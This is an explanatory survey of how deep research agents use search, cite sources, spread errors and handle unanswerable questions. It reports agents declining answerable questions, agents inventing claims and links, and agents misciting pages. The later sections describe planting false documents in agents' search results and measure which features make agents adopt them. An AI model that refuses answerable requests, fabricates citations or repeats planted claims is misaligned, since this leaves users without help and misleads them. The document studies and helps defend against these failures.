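On the answerable questions, o4-mini scored 62.5 percent without search and 73.2 percent with up to ten searches. With search available, raising its reasoning effort from low to high improved accuracy only from 74.1 to 74.6 percent and nearly tripled the cost per correct response. When the maximum number of searches varied from 0 to 19, the first search improved accuracy greatly, and accuracy peaked at about seven. For short factual questions, most of the benefit therefore came from access to facts. The experiment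 doesn't show how much extra reasoning would help without search.

To compare costs, Xie and colleagues count a question's cost as

generated tokens + 0.25 × input tokens + 500 × searches

and divide the total by the number of correct responses. The deep research version of o4-mini had the highest answer accuracy of the three related systems they compared, but it used about 38,900 of these units per correct response. Ordinary o4-mini with search used about 1,020.

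Search adds far more when the model's knowledge is out of date. In Walters and colleagues' test of changed facts, GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, got 24 of 103 questions right from memory, an error rate of 77 percent. With search, 91.8 percent of the answers it gave were correct.

### BrowseComp and what models already know

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find. A typical question describes an institution through several obscure events and asks for its name. According to Steel.dev's *BrowseComp* leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scored 84.4 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85.9 percent in their developers' own 2026 tests. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 90.4 percent in July.

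These scores measure a model together with its scaffold. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) ran 11 models with the same plain scaffold, which had search, page reading and a code tool but did not summarise old context. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 67.0 percent on BrowseComp in that setup, 19 points below Google's figure. Differences in prompts and grading may explain part of the gap, but a developer who uses the model with a simple search loop shouldn't expect to match the leaderboard score.

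Models can also answer some BrowseComp questions from what they already know. *LiveBrowseComp* tested models on the benchmark without tools, counting a question as solved if at least one of four attempts was right, and MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5 percent. The paper then introduced 335 new questions of similar difficulty, each depending on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days. People solved 30 percent of a sample of the old questions and 31 percent of the new ones, but every model scored lower on the new questions, by 14 to 36 points.

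The table compares models with and without search, in percent. In the BrowseComp rows, a question counts as solved if any of four attempts was right.

| Questions | Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | o4-mini | 62.5 | 73.2 |
| Facts that changed after training | GPT-5.6 Luna | 23.3 | 91.8 |
| BrowseComp | MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 73.0 |
| BrowseComp | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20.4 | 69.8 |
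| LiveBrowseComp | GPT-5.4 | under 2 | 43.2 |

GPT-5.4 owes almost all of its score on LiveBrowseComp to search, yet it still gets more than half of the questions wrong. Luna also needed recent facts but could usually find the answer on one page. Search therefore makes up for missing knowledge much better when the agent knows what to look for. Agents also struggle with questions that combine images with web pages. In *BrowseComp-V³* (2026), most models solved about 10 percent of the questions without tools, none solved more than 40 percent with them, and people solved 68 percent.

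### When search helps little or does harm

An agent can do worse with search than without it if the documents don't contain the answer. *LiveBrowseComp* tested this on a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents, after removing everything that supported the right answers and leaving irrelevant and misleading documents. The share of questions that six models solved in at least one of four attempts fell from 26.1 percent without search to 6.2 percent with it. Some of this drop may be harmless, because allowing four attempts rewards guessing, and an agent that finds no support for a guess may be right to abandon it. But a company that connects an agent to an incomplete internal archive could lose correct answers in the same way.

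More than half of the search queries used information that had first appeared in the models' own reasoning rather than in a document. When a search returned supporting evidence, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

Search can also make a model more likely to answer questions that have no answer, such as who won a future World Cup. In Xie and colleagues' tests, search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5 to 68.8 percent but lowered the rate of correct abstention on unanswerable ones from 54.7 to 47.7 percent. If errors on both kinds of question count equally, search helps overall as long as fewer than about two-thirds of the questions are unanswerable. More than half of the drop in abstention came from one small model, Hermes3-3B. Telling models that they could decline to answer raised abstention by 10 points in six of the models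 and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 1.5 points.

Access to facts helps less when the task depends mainly on judgement. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?*, gave seven models the methods from 300 machine learning papers and asked them to design the experiments. A model judge compared each plan with the published one and scored it out of 30. Search made no significant difference to the total scores of five models, but GPT-5.2's score fell from 18.22 to 16.77. Its choices of datasets, comparison methods and metrics improved slightly, while its plans for the experiments themselves worsened by more.

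The judge also recorded serious errors, such as inventing a dataset or choosing a metric that did not fit the task. With search, the rate of these errors nearly doubled for DeepSeek-V3.2, from 7.67 to 14.00 percent, and rose from 2.00 to 5.33 percent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. But the rate fell for four of the other five models, including from 13.33 to 9.33 percent for Kimi-K2. The average across all seven rose by less than a percentage point, so the benchmark doesn't show that search generally causes serious errors. The scoring may undervalue search, because a plan can lose points for using a suitable dataset that the original paper didn't use.

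Liu and colleagues got better results with a more structured procedure, in which the models chose datasets and comparison methods in one stage and designed the experiments in the next, using search and editing tools. GPT-5.2's score rose to 20.47, above its score without search, and DeepSeek's rate of serious errors fell to 2.67 percent. GPT-5.2 scored 18.51 with the stages separated but without the step-by-step use of tools or the detailed guidelines. The full procedure also involves many more steps than a single plan, and the comparison did not match their budgets.

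Search is better suited to finding factual errors in a finished text. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted wrong names, numbers and details in passages and asked models to find them. Without search, accuracy on the English passages ranged from 53.8 percent for Qwen3-8B to 84.9 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Always answering "uncertain" would score 50 percent. Adding web search results to the prompts of five Qwen3 models helped them detect, locate and correct the errors, generally more than turning on reasoning did. The weaker models gained most, though they could still do worse than the best models did without search.

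The contrast between these two tasks suggests that search should help most with questions about recent or obscure facts that some accessible document states plainly. A model can check a date on a web page, but it can't look up which experiment would best test a new method. For design and other work that depends on judgement, it makes sense to collect the facts in a separate step and then compare the result with one produced without search.

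### One agent or several in parallel

In Anthropic's internal research test, a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 percent. Anthropic doesn't give the two scores behind this relative gain. In one example, the task was to find the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The team divided the companies among its subagents and found the answers, while the single agent searched one step at a time and failed.

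The token budgets were probably far from equal. Anthropic reports that agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. It says teams work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". In its analysis of BrowseComp, token use alone explained 80 percent of the variation in performance, and token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95 percent.

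Those percentages describe how closely token use and scores moved together in Anthropic's data. They don't mean that more tokens would fix 80 percent of an agent's errors, or that tokens matter more than the model. Anthropic found that performance improved more from upgrading Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 than from doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget.

Later results on BrowseComp show a smaller advantage for multi-agent systems. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.3 percent as a single agent and 88.5 percent in a multi-agent setup, which removed about a quarter of its errors. Its successor, Claude Opus 5, scored 90.8 percent as a single agent with a budget of 10 million tokens, according to Steel.dev. A BrowseComp question has one answer at the end of a chain of clues, so there is less work to divide among agents than when listing hundreds of board members.

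Parallel agents also save time. Anthropic cut research time by up to 90 percent on complex queries by running several subagents in parallel and letting each use several tools at once. But the lead agent had to wait for the slowest subagent in each batch and could not redirect any of them while waiting. Vague instructions also led to wasted work. When subagents were told only to research the semiconductor shortage, one looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's research on 2025 supply chains.

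### Where further searching stops paying

Comparing agents by how many searches they make can be misleading. In Hu and colleagues' web tests, GPT-5 averaged 8.8 searches per short question and answered 71.7 percent correctly, while Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 15.6 searches and answered 38.0 percent correctly. An agent may search more because it is thorough or because it can't find the answer. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) instead found that accuracy was higher when agents made more tool calls, but it compared agents during training, which may have improved their use of search results as well as increasing the number of calls.

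A better test is to run the same agent with different limits on tool calls. *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026) did this with DeepSeek V4-Flash on questions about linked records. Accuracy rose sharply as the limit increased from 10 to 30 calls, then levelled off. With a limit of 10, the agent ran out of calls on 62 of 148 questions in one set and 118 of 258 in another. With a limit of 30, it ran out on only 3 and 11. The agent averaged 11 to 13 turns once it had enough calls, so the higher limit mainly let it finish the longer searches.

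Harder searches can justify a higher limit on tool calls. In *DeepStress* (2026), the ranking of agents by correct answers became reasonably stable only after about 50 tool calls, and models with high reasoning effort kept improving beyond that. But each extra call tends to find less. In *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World* (2026), the number of new relevant facts found by each successive call declined for all three agents, including GPT-5, and could be close to zero by the sixteenth call.

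Allowing an agent more searches during training doesn't necessarily help either. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) tested four training methods, each with limits of 4 and 32 search turns. Three scored about 5 percent higher with the limit of 4, and the fourth scored about the same with both.

A developer can find a suitable limit by running a sample of real requests at several limits and recording how often the agent runs out. A higher limit may help if that happens often, but if the agent usually stops early with a wrong answer, the problem probably lies elsewhere. Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, studied questions that models had first answered wrongly from memory. Placing the right page at the top of the search results often wasn't enough, because the agents didn't open it. Putting the decisive passage directly into the context raised accuracy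 by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron, compared with a neutral control. Even then, Nemotron used up its search budget and returned no answer in 19 of 51 runs. Since it already had the evidence it needed, reserving the last call for an answer might have helped more than another search.

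## Checking the claims and citations in a research report

A deep research agent can find the right facts and still misreport them or cite the wrong page. To check a report, a reader has to answer five questions, and each usually takes more work than the one before. The table uses the history of the costume award as an example.

| Question | How a report can pass this check and fail the next |
|---|---|
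| Does the link lead to a page? | The page exists, but it is about film editing |
| Is the page relevant? | The page lists costume winners, but names a different winner for that year |
| Does the page support the statement? | The page agrees with the report, but both have the wrong date |
| Is the statement true? | Every statement is true, but the history leaves out a major dispute |
| Is anything important missing? | – |

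A statement can be true even if its link is invented or it has no citation, so a claim that fails an early check still needs the later ones. In *DREAM* (2026), a comparison of open-source research agents, Tongyi Deep Research scored almost zero for citation integrity (1.03) because it rarely tied its claims to sources. But it scored 55.1 for factuality, higher than LangChain Open Deep Research's 44.6. Under the grading instructions in *CompareDR* (2026), a model judge gives separate verdicts on the citation and the fact, and does not count a page that fails to load as evidence against a statement.

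A cited page can be relevant and still contradict the report. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a statement that calls the Taylor series a finite sum and cites a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite sum. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) classifies an error as major if the source never discusses the claim, gives a different figure or states the opposite, and as minor if the claim goes further than the source, for example by applying one hospital's result to all hospitals.

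### Dead and invented links

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, April 2026) reports how often links in AI answers lead nowhere. The researchers' program requested each page and, if the request failed, looked up the address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. If the archive had a copy, the page had once existed, so the researchers counted the link as dead. If there was no copy, they counted the link as invented. They left out pages that blocked automated requests, since most of those still work in a browser.

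The table shows their results on 100 research questions. The last column multiplies the number of links by the share invented.

| System | Links per question | Dead | Invented | Invented links per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 113.1 | 5.2% | 13.3% | 15.0 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 41.2 | 6.6% | 3.5% | 1.4 |
| Eight models with search | 3.0–24.3 | 0–5.2% | 3.0–8.8% | 0.2–1.1 |

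On average, a Gemini report therefore contained about 15 invented links among 113, and an OpenAI report between one and two among 41. Together, the two agents invented 10.7 percent of their links, compared with 4.8 percent for the eight models with search. Gemini supplied 73 percent of the agents' links, so the higher combined rate doesn't show that deep research agents in general invent more links. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight models with search. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, though they could not inspect either system.

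The method can wrongly classify a real page as invented if the archive never saved it. The researchers call their estimates lower bounds, but this error would make the estimated rate of invented links too high. Some of the dead pages may also have been online when the agent cited them.

Failure rates also vary by subject. A second test covered three models with search across 32 academic fields. The share of links that were dead or invented ranged from 5.4 percent in business to 11.4 percent in theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share was 4.0 percent in mathematics and 17.4 percent in healthcare and medicine.

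### Pages that do not support the statement

Most links work, and most lead to a page on the right topic. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, May 2026) reports how 14 models did on the first three checks. Each model ran as a research agent with web search and answered questions from a set of 130. Model judges then compared the statements with the cited pages. The table shows the percentage of citations that passed each check for seven of the models.

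| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

The scoring in the last column may be too strict. A statement failed if the page didn't address it or the judge was uncertain. The program also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, even if it was intended only for the last one.

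When the limit on the agents' tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported statements fell from 78.6 to 16.7 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0 to 57.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The scores for working links and relevant pages stayed above 92 percent. Onweller and colleagues think models mix up facts when they have to combine many pages. But the reports may also have made different or more detailed statements after more searching, so we can't attribute the decline to this confusion alone. Still, a limit that helps an agent find one scarce fact may be too high for writing a well-cited report.

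*ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that research products supported their statements with citations more reliably than their base models did. In July 2025, the researchers asked the systems for literature surveys on the topics of 100 published surveys. The cited page supported 78.9 percent of the cited statements from OpenAI Deep Research, which ran on o3, but only 31.4 percent of those from o3 with ordinary search and page-reading tools. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 72.9 percent as a research product and 59.2 percent with ordinary tools. The base models could make at most five tool calls, so the budgets were not equal. In one easily missed error, the OpenAI product described a real paper's method correctly but credited the work to "Kulkarni", who was not one of its authors.

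Venkit, Laban and colleagues, in *DeepTRACE*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, audited nine public systems with 303 questions. The data date from 27 August 2025. A program split each answer into statements, and a model judge marked which of the listed sources supported each one. The researchers then calculated

citation accuracy = citations whose source supports the statement / all citations

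The score is the percentage of a report's citations that lead to supporting pages, so a report with four such citations out of seven scores 57 percent. The paper's abstract gives a range of 40 to 80 percent across systems, but the lowest score in its tables is 31.4 percent, for GPT-5 with ordinary web search. GPT-5's deep research mode had the highest score, at 79.1 percent. The score for Gemini's research mode is 50.3 percent in the table but 40.3 percent in the text.

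According to the same audit, 12.5 percent of the relevant statements from GPT-5's research mode and 97.5 percent of those from Perplexity's were not supported by any listed source. These figures may be unreliable, because for three of the seven systems in that table, the percentages of relevant and unsupported statements add up to exactly 100, even though the two measures have different denominators.

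All these studies rely on model judges, which also make mistakes. Leung and colleagues tested eight judges on 624 statement-citation pairs, with labels that a person had reviewed. The judges' agreement with those labels on whether the page supported the statement ranged from a kappa of 0.58 to 0.70. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest but cost about 49 times as much per decision as GPT-OSS-120B, and the difference in their scores could be due to chance. A cheap judge may therefore be good enough to pick out citations for a person to read.

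### Whether the statement is true

Checking citations misses statements that have none and passes statements that repeat a source's mistake. To find these errors, a checker has to search beyond the report's own sources, which is hard even for specialists. In *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), PhD-level specialists checked reports on questions from their own fields. The researchers already knew the correct verdict on 143 of the statements, 120 of which contained planted errors, such as a reversed cause and effect. The specialists did not know which statements were part of this test, and they judged only 60.8 percent of the 143 correctly.

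That is 56 mistakes, and only 23 of the hidden statements were true, so the specialists misjudged at least 33 of the planted errors. Someone who rejected every statement would have scored about 84 percent. The result shows that specialists can overlook errors, but it doesn't measure their accuracy on an ordinary report, where most statements may be true.

Huang and colleagues then improved the labels with a procedure they call Audit-then-Score:

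1. Specialists label each statement as supported, contradicted or inconclusive.
2. An agent checks the same statements and submits its evidence wherever it disagrees with a label.
3. A specialist compares the two arguments and changes the label if the agent's is stronger.
4. The researchers score the agent against the revised labels.

Accuracy on the hidden statements rose to 80.4 percent after one audit, 85.3 after two and 90.9 after three, with a stronger agent each time. In the first audit, the specialists corrected 32 of their 56 wrong labels (57 percent) and changed 4 of their 87 right labels to wrong ones (5 percent). They corrected none of the 16 mistakes on which the agent was also wrong. Some of the improvement may also have come from giving the specialists a second look.

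The specialists spent about two-thirds of their total time labelling the statements in the first round and the rest on the three audits.

The researchers also built an automatic checker, DeepFact-Eval, which searches for documents and asks detailed questions about each one. With GPT-4.1, it agreed with the final labels on 83.4 percent of statements and cost $1.16 per statement. Checking related statements in groups of ten cut the cost to $0.21 per statement but lowered accuracy to 76.3 percent. Four older fact-checking programs scored between 52.5 and 58.5 percent, while always answering "supported" would have scored about 60 percent.

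### What a report leaves out

To measure omissions, Li and colleagues compared each report's references with those in the experts' published survey on the same subject. OpenAI Deep Research cited 3.3 percent of the experts' references and Gemini cited 3.6 percent. These figures exaggerate the omissions. The surveys had 153 references on average and OpenAI's reports about ten, so even a report whose references were all on the experts' list would have covered only about 6.5 percent of it. Several references may also support the same point, so a report can omit a reference without omitting the point.

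Checking a report against a list of required content is a more direct test. *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark that Perplexity published in February, has 100 tasks with an average of 39 criteria each. Specialists wrote the criteria with help from a language model. About half concern facts, and about a fifth concern breadth and depth. The table shows the percentage of available points that four systems earned.

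| System | Facts | Breadth and depth | Citations | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research with Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.9 | 66.0 | 64.6 | 70.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with search and code tools | 57.9 | 57.3 | 56.2 | 59.8 |
| Gemini Deep Research (December 2025 preview) | 54.9 | 59.9 | 51.5 | 59.0 |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o3, June 2025) | 51.4 | 51.4 | 45.8 | 52.1 |

The citation score mainly rewards citing primary documents. A score of 64.6 therefore doesn't mean that 64.6 percent of the citations support their statements.

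The first two rows come close to a matched-budget test of a research scaffold. Both systems used Claude Opus 4.6, and Perplexity's used only 13 percent more input tokens and 8 percent more output tokens, so the extra tokens are unlikely to explain much of its lead of nearly 11 points. However, Perplexity built the benchmark and chose the prompts for the plain model. The tasks came from requests that had left Perplexity's users dissatisfied, which may have worked against its system. Perplexity's system came first with every judge, but its score depended on which one was used. It scored 70.5 with Gemini 3 Pro and 50.4 with GPT-5.2.

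On contested questions, a report can leave out one side of the argument. Venkit and colleagues tested this with 168 debate questions. They called an answer one-sided if it lacked statements for one of the two sides, and called a one-sided answer overconfident if it was worded with the highest level of confidence. The table gives percentages for each company's ordinary search mode, then its research mode.

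| Company | One-sided, search / research | Overconfident, search / research |
|---|---|---|
| You.com | 51.6 / 63.1 | 19.4 / 19.6 |
| Microsoft (Bing, Copilot Think Deeper) | 48.7 / 94.8 | 29.5 / 0.0 |
| Perplexity | 83.4 / 63.1 | 81.6 / 5.6 |
| OpenAI (GPT-4.5, GPT-5) | 90.4 / 54.7 | 70.7 / 15.2 |

Three of the four research modes were much less overconfident, but all four still gave one-sided answers to most of the questions. The wording of the questions may partly explain this. One was "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", which calls for arguments on only one side. A user who wants both sides should ask for them.

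### Repairing links and claims

Links are the easiest part of a report to fix automatically. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool, urlhealth, that tests a link and looks it up in the archive, and let them replace bad links before answering. On 435 questions, the share of links confirmed dead or invented fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

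The true failure rates are probably higher, because the tool could not classify 10 to 20 percent of the links. When the researchers opened a sample of these links in a real browser, 11 percent were dead. At that rate, another 1 to 2 percent of all links would be dead. How well repair works also depends on the model. The much smaller GPT-5 nano called the tool but kept proposing links the tool had flagged, and 7.5 percent of its final links did not work. The test didn't measure whether the replacement pages supported the statements, so a repaired link still needs the other checks.

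A model can correct a claim when it receives evidence against the claim. In *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026), a Qwen model made 33 unsupported claims in 512 attempts. It corrected all 33 after receiving disqualifying evidence, but none after a response with no information. In a separate experiment with 64 cases, automatic checking reduced errors by 10 without making any right answers wrong. A developer should therefore give the model the relevant passage instead of just asking it to check its work.

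Finding that passage is often the hardest step. *RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) presents a tool that checks the references in scientific manuscripts. The tool could get free full text for only 57.6 percent of references. It found the relevant evidence 98 percent of the time when searching abstracts, but 68 percent when searching complete papers. A tool like this has to list the references it couldn't check, or readers may assume they passed.

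### What a reader should check first

A program can test every link with little effort, so readers should spend their time on the statements that matter most to their decision. For each one, they should open the cited page, find the passage and compare the names, figures and dates with those in the report. They should also check whether the report applies the finding more widely than the source does. If an important statement has no citation, or a mistake in it would have serious consequences, they should look for an independent source.

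Before reading the report, the reader can list the topics it should cover, then check whether any are missing. On a contested question, searching separately for the strongest opposing case also helps.

Checking a random sample of the remaining statements gives a rough idea of the report's overall quality. If 30 percent of them are unsupported, checking ten will turn up at least one unsupported statement about 97 percent of the time. If 10 percent are unsupported, the chance is only about 65 percent, so finding none in ten checks doesn't show that the rest of the report is sound.

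## How errors enter and spread during a research run

A finished report usually doesn't show which step of the research produced a wrong statement. The trajectory, a record of the agent's plans, searches and notes, can show this. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, examined 2,790 trajectories from three models running in two agent frameworks. They divided each trajectory into stretches of work with a single aim, such as a search or a comparison, and marked those in which a mistaken or unsupported judgement affected the answer. They did not count failed searches or mistakes that the agent later corrected.

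At least one harmful stretch appeared in 67.7 percent of all runs and 36.9 percent of successful ones, so a right answer doesn't show that the research behind it was sound.

### Four types of error

Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, describe a research run as a loop of planning, searching and summarising, and sort its errors into four types. Suppose that a user asks for a history of controversies over the costume award since 2000. All four could occur in one run:

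1. **Departure from the request.** The plan leaves out "since 2000", and the agent spends its first searches on the 1950s.
2. **Unsupported claim.** A page lists one year's nominees, and a famous designer is not among them. The agent writes in its notes that the Academy disqualified the designer, although no page says so.
3. **Neglected evidence.** The search results include the Academy's eligibility rules, which explain the omission, but the agent never uses them.
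4. **Action built on an earlier error.** The agent searches for the reasons behind the disqualification and plans a section about it.

The last step would make sense if the disqualification had happened, so someone who reviewed that step alone would see nothing wrong with it.

A claim may be unsupported because the agent invented it, or because the agent found support for it but cited the wrong page. The agent may depart from the request by pursuing something else, or by never addressing a restriction.

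### Error rates in six systems

Zhan and colleagues measured these errors on DeepHalluBench, a set of 100 tasks chosen to provoke errors, so the rates below don't describe ordinary use. To build the set, they ran two other research agents on 322 candidate questions, kept the 75 with the highest error scores (25 from each of three sources), and added 25 questions that have no answer. All columns except neglected evidence are percentages.

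| System | Invented claims | Miscited claims | Neglected evidence (0–1) | Off-request actions | Ignored restrictions | Actions built on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0 | 11.0 | 0.28 | 0.4 | 18.8 | 1.1 |
| OpenAI | 14.6 | 7.5 | 0.31 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| Perplexity | 9.8 | 12.2 | 0.39 | 3.1 | 18.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen | 11.5 | 11.4 | 0.24 | 1.9 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| Grok | 15.1 | 12.6 | 0.48 | – | – | – |
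| Salesforce | 10.6 | 21.4 | 0.10 | 2.2 | 28.5 | 0.9 |

Grok's interface does not show its plans, so the researchers could not score its planning.

The score for neglected evidence is not a share of claims. A program groups similar passages from the search results and ranks the groups by relevance to the request. Each group that the agent ignores adds a penalty:

penalty = passages in the group × lower-ranked groups used / rank

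If the agent ignored the second-ranked group, which has three passages, but used four lower-ranked groups, the ignored group adds 6 to the total. The program then divides the total by an estimate of the worst possible total.

Four of the six systems had nearly the same share of unsupported claims, between 22 and 23 percent (the sum of the first two columns). They differed mainly in how many of those claims had support somewhere in the search results. Small differences may also come from errors by the checking program, which was 95.2 percent accurate on a standard set of claims about Wikipedia articles and 87.3 percent accurate on scientific claims.

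Salesforce's open-source agent neglected the least evidence but ignored the most restrictions. Zhan and colleagues suggest that it searched more narrowly and so had less evidence to overlook. An agent can therefore score well on using its evidence partly because it gathered little.

Agents that search too little may also fabricate information. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* sorts failures into 14 kinds. Fabrication was the most common, at 19.0 percent of all failures, followed by gathering too little outside information, at 16.3 percent. The two tended to occur in the same reports. Failure to cross-check important or conflicting information made up another 8.7 percent.

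### How an early error spreads

In the table, at most 1.8 percent of planned actions build on earlier errors, but one such action can misdirect everything that follows. The column also leaves out false statements that an agent repeats. To trace those as well, Zhan and colleagues linked two errors when the earlier one implied the later one. In runs by Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57 percent of the errors that led to others occurred in the first third of the run.

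This is weaker evidence than it seems that early errors are especially harmful. An error can only lead to one that comes after it. If two linked errors fell at random points in a run, the earlier one would fall in the first third 56 percent of the time:

1 − (2/3)² ≈ 0.56

The result may therefore show only that early errors have more time to spread.

The type of step may matter more than its position. Wang and colleagues found that searching was common but relatively rarely the harmful step. Error rates were much higher when agents chose between candidates or wrote the final answer. This makes sense, because an agent can search for a wrong name without harm until it treats that name as established and later steps use it without checking it again. One such error can then make many later steps wrong, unlike in the earlier calculation, which assumed independent steps.

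### Early findings and repeated content

Zhan and colleagues report that agents favour what they find first. Agents used far fewer passages in the later parts of a run, and the score for neglected evidence tended to rise, even when later searches returned more relevant pages. An agent that found one account of a costume dispute early in a run might then ignore a better one.

Some of this decline could be harmless, since later searches may only confirm what the agent already knows. A stronger model did not remove the decline. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in Salesforce's agent, its use of early evidence barely changed, from 38.9 to 39.4 percent. This test covered only 20 questions.

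Zhan and colleagues conclude that agents have a second bias, towards information that appears many times. Among the most relevant quarter of passage groups, agents ignored 83.6 percent of the small groups and 74.4 percent of the large ones.

The measure counts a group as used if the agent used any passage in it, so it would show a gap between groups and single passages even if the agent had no preference for repetition. If each passage independently had a 16.4 percent chance of being used, the agent would ignore a single passage 83.6 percent of the time but a group of two only 70 percent of the time. The data therefore don't establish that the agent prefers repeated information. Repetition could still mislead the agent, because ten news sites may copy the same mistaken story about a costume designer while the correction appears on one page.

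### Questions with no answer

To create unanswerable questions, the researchers changed one detail in answerable ones. For example, one question described a university founded between 2000 and 2003 that had celebrated the 10th anniversary of a campus abroad by 2023. They changed "10th" to "50th", so the correct response was to report that no answer exists.

The table shows the number of questions out of 25 in each group. The middle column is each system's total refusals minus the unanswerable questions it declined.

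| System | Answerable: right | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Perplexity | 4 | 13 | 8 |
| Qwen | 0 | 12 | 18 |
| Grok | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Salesforce | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Salesforce's agent did best on unanswerable questions, but only because it declined most questions of either kind. Gemini, Perplexity and Grok declined more answerable questions than unanswerable ones. OpenAI's agent was the only one that answered some questions correctly and also declined more unanswerable questions than answerable ones, though the difference was just three questions. Developers who test whether an agent can say it found nothing should therefore include answerable questions too.

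### One false document

An agent can also reach a false conclusion by accurately repeating a bad source. Zhu, Li and colleagues tested this with 100 research tasks in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (July 2026). For each task, they made up a specific false conclusion and had a model write documents supporting it. One task was to find out how to model an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation is uncertain. The false documents claimed that a program called Gaussian 23 had solved the problem with a new keyword, and that 92 percent of research groups in the field already used it.

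The researchers placed these documents among the search results of two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each run with three models. A report had to endorse the conclusion, not just mention it, to count as adopting it.

Without a false document, no report adopted the false conclusion, which is unsurprising because an agent is unlikely to invent the same software feature by chance. An average of 54.7 percent of reports adopted it with one false document. More false documents raised the rate only slightly, to 61.0 percent with three and 58.3 percent with five.

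The next tests used up to three documents and varied one feature at a time:

| Feature | Condition | Reports adopting the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Authority of the source | High / medium / low | 61.0% / 57.7% / 46.2% |
| Style | Paper / blog / news / social post | 61.0% / 53.0% / 44.0% / 37.5% |
| Place in the search results | Top / spread out / bottom | 66.2% / 65.5% / 64.5% |
| Time of arrival | First search / during research / just before writing | 40.5% / 44.2% / 85.5% |

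A false page at the bottom of the search results was almost as harmful as one at the top. Style mattered more than rank, but the papers were also longer than the posts, at 1,200 to 2,000 words compared with 120 to 300, so the models may have been persuaded by the additional detail rather than the style.

Timing had the largest effect. Later searches could contradict documents that arrived with the first search or push them out of the agent's notes, but after the last search the agent went straight on to write the report. WebThinker's rate was 27.7 percent for early documents, compared with DeerFlow's 53.3 percent, but it rose to 87.7 percent for late documents, slightly above DeerFlow's 83.3 percent. WebThinker's advantage with early documents therefore probably came from the research that followed, not from better judgement when writing.

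Gemini Deep Research was also vulnerable, with a rate of 27 percent for one document and 54 percent for three. It was much more sensitive to a source's authority, and only 8 percent of its reports adopted conclusions from low-authority sources. But the researchers had to supply these documents as local files, and an agent may treat a user's own files differently from pages it finds online.

### Recognising a false document and still using it

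The models running the open-source agents often adopted these documents' conclusions during a long research task, even though they could recognise the documents as misleading. Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with web search, including all three that ran the agents, had each classed it as misleading.

The two tasks differed in their instructions as well as their length. For the checking task, the researchers told the models to be sceptical and to look for evidence of one document's central claim. For the research task, they asked the models to answer a question. The researchers also revised or discarded any document that a checker accepted, so the experiment doesn't measure how often models recognise misleading documents in general. It does show that models that can check a claim don't always do so during research.

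*DRNOISE* (2026) helps explain why. Its 100 tasks require an agent to combine several records, such as safety certificates and delivery logs, to find which supplier met two conditions. Adding one document that directly named the wrong supplier cut GPT-5.4's accuracy from 81.7 to 15.7 percent, and three other strong models lost 70 to 88 points. The test is deliberately hard, because no single true document states the answer.

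GPT-5.4 searched less when the false document was present, averaging 4.5 searches instead of 7.1, and it retrieved a complete set of records for 16 of the 100 tasks instead of 45. But it could usually resolve the conflict once it had all the evidence. When the researchers put all the records and the false document into its prompt, it answered 91 of the 100 questions correctly.

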